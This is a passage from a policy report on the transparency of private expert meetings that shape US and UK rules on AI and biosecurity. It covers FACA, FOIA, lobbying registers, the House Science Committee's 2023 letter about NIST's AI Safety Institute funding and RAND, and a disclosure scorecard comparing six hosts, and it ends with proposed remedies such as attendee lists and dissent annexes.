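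The Johns Hopkins meeting was clearly outside the Act, because the center called it and set the questions, and the 19 US officials who attended did not run it. The center also said that its conclusions were not a consensus. That statement would have mattered more if a federal department had been the host, because the exception for workshops depends on the lack of a consensus. The law gives agencies a reason to avoid collective conclusions, even though outsiders would learn much more from a vote with recorded objections than from a collection of individual remarks.

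NTI's AIxBio Global Forum looks more like an advisory committee. Its members include policymakers, and NTI says the forum will issue statements and recommendations to shape national and global rules. It would probably count as an advisory committee if a US agency ran it and sought its collective advice, but however much influence it has, it does not count because NTI runs it.

The workshops that the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) held for the standards agency NIST come closest to being covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, because NIST paid for them. In its 1989 ruling on the Act, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a 1972 Senate report saying that the bill covered groups an official brought together "by contract or other arrangement". But it also quoted a later report, agreed by both houses, saying that the Act did not apply to organisations with federal contracts. The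 workshops were probably outside the Act, because federal staff held only five of the twelve places on EBRC's planning committee and participants gave individual comments on worksheets. A court might have taken a different view if NIST had chosen the guests and approved the agenda itself.

### The rules for the National Academies

The National Academies have separate rules. In 1989 the Court interpreted "utilized" to include groups formed by bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. In 1997 Congress excluded the Academies' committees from the definition and set conditions for them.

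The conditions fall on the agency as well as the Academies. Under the U.S. Code, an agency that has an agreement with the National Academy of Sciences may not use a committee's advice if the agency managed the committee, or if the Academy failed to follow the required steps. The Academy must:

- publish the names and short biographies of proposed members and invite comments on them
- try to balance the membership, and disclose any conflict of interest it cannot avoid
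- open the meetings where the committee gathers evidence from outsiders
- publish a summary of its closed meetings, including who attended and what they discussed
- publish the final report and the names of its main outside reviewers

Members can argue in private about what to conclude, while outsiders can see who the members are and what evidence they heard. Most private hosts instead hear the evidence in private and then publish a conclusion.

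The Academy itself judges whether a committee is balanced, and it can withhold sensitive material under exceptions to the rules. The rules also stop applying once the report is complete, so they did not prevent the National Academies from briefing Congress in closed sessions about their 2025 study of AI and the life sciences.

### Information requests, diaries and registers

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. It does not cover Congress or private bodies, so nobody can use it to get a think tank's notes. An agency official's emails about a meeting may be available, however. The Washington Examiner used such records to trace how Ben Buchanan came to the White House on loan from a think tank.

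Freedom of Information Act requests work better when a meeting's host publishes the guest list, because otherwise a requester has to guess which agency to ask. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security named its guests, so a journalist would know to write to the five departments that together sent nine officials. Six others came from the National Security Council, which is not subject to the Act under a 1996 appeals court ruling. Agencies can also withhold classified material, confidential business information and internal advice, which make up much of what people discuss at these meetings.

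Officials' diaries help less because no general US law requires officials to publish them. The Biden White House released its visitor logs, but the Johns Hopkins center held its meeting at a hotel, so the logs would not show it.

The federal lobbying register covers people paid to lobby whose work passes certain thresholds. AI companies file reports in it that list the subjects they raised and the agencies they contacted. Much think-tank work falls outside the legal definition of lobbying, including testimony, published reports and written answers to an official's request. A company's entry may show that it lobbied on AI, but not that one of its staff spent a day meeting with the people writing the rules.

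Nonprofits file yearly accounts with the tax authorities, who make them public. The accounts give income, spending and senior staff salaries, but charities may keep their donors' names private. Foundations have to list the grants they make, so a payment is often easier to find in the funder's filing. The Johns Hopkins center is part of a university, and the university's filing doesn't show the center's finances separately.

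The UK has no law like FACA. Under a government code, official scientific advisory committees should publish their minutes and members' interests, but a think-tank workshop is not such a committee, even if a department requested it. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers government departments, but they can withhold material about policy still in development or advice that officials might give less frankly if it were public. Parliament exempted the Advanced Research + Invention Agency from the Act. Nicole Wheeler, who works there, is a named member of NTI's forum.

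British departments publish regular lists of the outside organisations that ministers and the most senior officials have met, with a few words on the subject of each meeting. This is more than the US requires, but the lists would usually omit the staff who attend technical workshops. The statutory lobbying register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the top civil servants on behalf of clients, so it leaves out think tanks and companies' own employees.

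These sources work best together, but there is usually little to connect them until someone hears about a meeting. A reporter with that tip can compare the funder's grant list with an agency's emails.

### The House Science Committee's letter

Journalists and legislators looked closely at RAND in December 2023 over research money. The case did not concern a meeting, but it illustrates what outside pressure can and cannot achieve.

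Biden's executive order had led to a new AI Safety Institute at NIST. On 14 December six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about how the institute would fund research. They included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders of two subcommittees (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). Three signatories came from each party, which makes the letter harder to dismiss as partisan than the one Ted Cruz wrote about RAND the following year.

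Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that the members wanted to know how the institute would award money and who would oversee it. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* reports that they also criticised AI safety research for findings that refer back to one another, too little rigorous criticism, and disagreement over basic definitions.

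The letter did not name the organisations expected to receive the money. The claim that RAND was one of them comes from *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a news story that several websites reposted. The story cites two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. NIST had not announced any recipients, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. The link is plausible, but two anonymous sources are weak evidence for it, and one worked for a company with its own interest in how NIST would test AI.

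According to the same story, the letter's footnotes provide a firmer connection by citing a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. A RAND spokeswoman objected to the committee's account of the think tank's work, according to *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), Techno Artists News' reworded copy of the story.

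NIST confirmed that it had received the letter and said it would respond through the proper channels. On 19 December it asked outside experts and companies for their views on standards for testing AI models. An account republished by AIPressRoom found it unclear whether the letter had prompted the request. By the end of the month, DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) described the matter as a concern about RAND's influence over NIST. This went further than the letter, which did not name RAND as a recipient.

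The committee could press NIST because Congress oversees the agency and its budget. Congress has less power over a think tank that spends a foundation's money, although it can call the think tank's staff to testify. But the criticism of findings that refer back to one another also applies to meeting reports, because the same specialists often attend several meetings and then cite one another's summaries, none of which has to pass academic review.

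### What six hosts disclosed

The comparison below covers six private meetings or series, including EBRC's, which NIST paid for. It shows whether each host published who attended, who paid, the agenda, participants' conflicts of interest, any dissent, and which officials were present.

An item earns two points if the host published it in full and one if the host published part of it, for example by describing guests without naming them all. Dissent earns two points only if the host says how many people, or what kind of people, disagreed. An employer's name does not count as a statement of conflicts of interest. "Not published" means the host's complete report on the meeting omits the item. "Not found" means the item did not turn up in the host's public record, though the host may have published it elsewhere. Both score zero, so a total with several "not found" entries is a minimum.

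| Meeting | Attendees | Funder | Agenda | Conflicts | Dissent | Officials | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich exercise, February 2025 | Published | Published | Published | Not found | Partly | Published | 9 |
| EBRC workshops for NIST, 2024 | Partly | Published | Published | Not found | Partly | Partly | 7 |
| Johns Hopkins center, November 2023 | Published | Not published | Published | Not published | Not published | Published | 6 |
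| FAS roundtable, June 2025 | Partly | Published | Partly | Not found | Partly | Partly | 6 |
| AIxBio Global Forum | Partly | Not found | Partly | Not found | Not found | Partly | 3 |
| RAND and Helena, January 2026 | Partly | Not found | Partly | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 |

The Munich exercise scored highest because NTI named all 14 participants, its funder and the choices it put to them. NTI's forum scored much lower, so disclosure can vary widely between events run by the same host.

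The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) have equal scores for nearly opposite reasons. The Johns Hopkins center named every participant but did not say who funded the meeting or what participants disagreed about. FAS named its funder and reported some disagreement, but gave only examples of who attended. A reader would need all of this information to judge either report.

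The lowest score is the least reliable. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues describe the 22 guests by type in their workshop summary. The summary does not mention officials, so it is possible that none came, but RAND's full proceedings may give more detail.

None of the six is known to have published participants' conflicts of interest. Agencies must check the interests of official advisory committee members against federal ethics rules. Private hosts could ask each guest for a one-line statement covering grants from the meeting's funder and any product the proposed measures would affect. Such statements would have helped readers of the Munich paper judge its praise for the DNA synthesis industry.

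### Possible remedies

Applying FACA to private meetings would be a poor solution. A federal official would have to approve the agenda and attend, and could end the meeting at any time. This would give the government control over groups that sometimes criticise it. Applying the law this way would also raise the constitutional problems that the Supreme Court wanted to avoid. Hosts can adopt the useful parts of FACA voluntarily.

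A list of attendees is the easiest record for a host to publish. The objection is that some people would stay away or speak less freely. The Federal Reserve study suggests that publicity makes debate more cautious, but it measured the effect of publishing what people said, not who was there. Officials and company staff attended the Johns Hopkins meeting, although the list later became public. Some members of NTI's forum prefer to stay anonymous. A host could leave such people off the list and state how many there were and what kind of organisation they came from. Hosts that use the Chatham House Rule would have to switch to the not-for-attribution format to publish a list.

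Publishing a list of people with sensitive knowledge of pathogens also raises a modest security concern, because the list might interest a hostile intelligence service. Most of these people already publish research or hold public posts, so this concern would rarely justify hiding a whole list.

A dissent annex would let any participant add a short objection to the report in their own words, with or without a name. With one, readers could have learned whether anyone at the Johns Hopkins meeting opposed mandatory testing, and why. In a group of 15 or 20, readers might easily guess who wrote an anonymous objection, so the host should describe the person's field only when several guests share it. Officials might still be unable to contribute. The annex need not delay publication much if the host sets a deadline of about a week. The host can check the objections for dangerous detail, as it does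 the report.

Inviting comments on a draft has greater drawbacks. It would catch mistakes, and protein designers who had not attended could say whether a proposed safeguard would work on their models. But every reviewer may ask for changes, and the final text tends to reflect the most cautious reviewers' views. Companies and funders could also use the review to soften criticism. The host should therefore ask for corrections, not approval, allow perhaps ten days, and name the organisations that commented. If the report is urgent, the host can publish it first and add corrections later.

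Open sessions would do the most to help people who were not invited. A host could, like the Academies, hear evidence in public and discuss it in private. An online session needs no large room, and two hours of talks and questions would let protein designers challenge a claim before it reached a report. Speakers might save anything interesting for the closed part, but the public would still learn what evidence the guests had started from. Smaller hosts could instead publish their questions two weeks ahead and accept written comments from anyone.

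The security objection applies to only some of the discussion. Participants at the FAS roundtable suggested publishing findings from AI model tests for "transparency and democratic accountability" and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. The same division would suit most meetings. FACA requires an agency that closes a session to give its reasons in writing. A host could do the same in a sentence, saying whether it was protecting a speaker, a company's secrets or dangerous information.

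Hosts have little reason to disclose more about their meetings if officials use their reports anyway. Agencies could change that with a rule modelled on the one for the Academies. It would require an agency to say when it relied on a private meeting to make a policy, and to cite only reports that disclosed the attendees, the funder and any dissent. This would put the duty on the government, which the public can hold to account, and leave private groups free to meet as they like. Officials could still use the advice without citing it, and outsiders would have trouble proving that they had. But hosts want agencies to cite them, partly to show their funders that the work matters, so many would probably disclose more to be cited.
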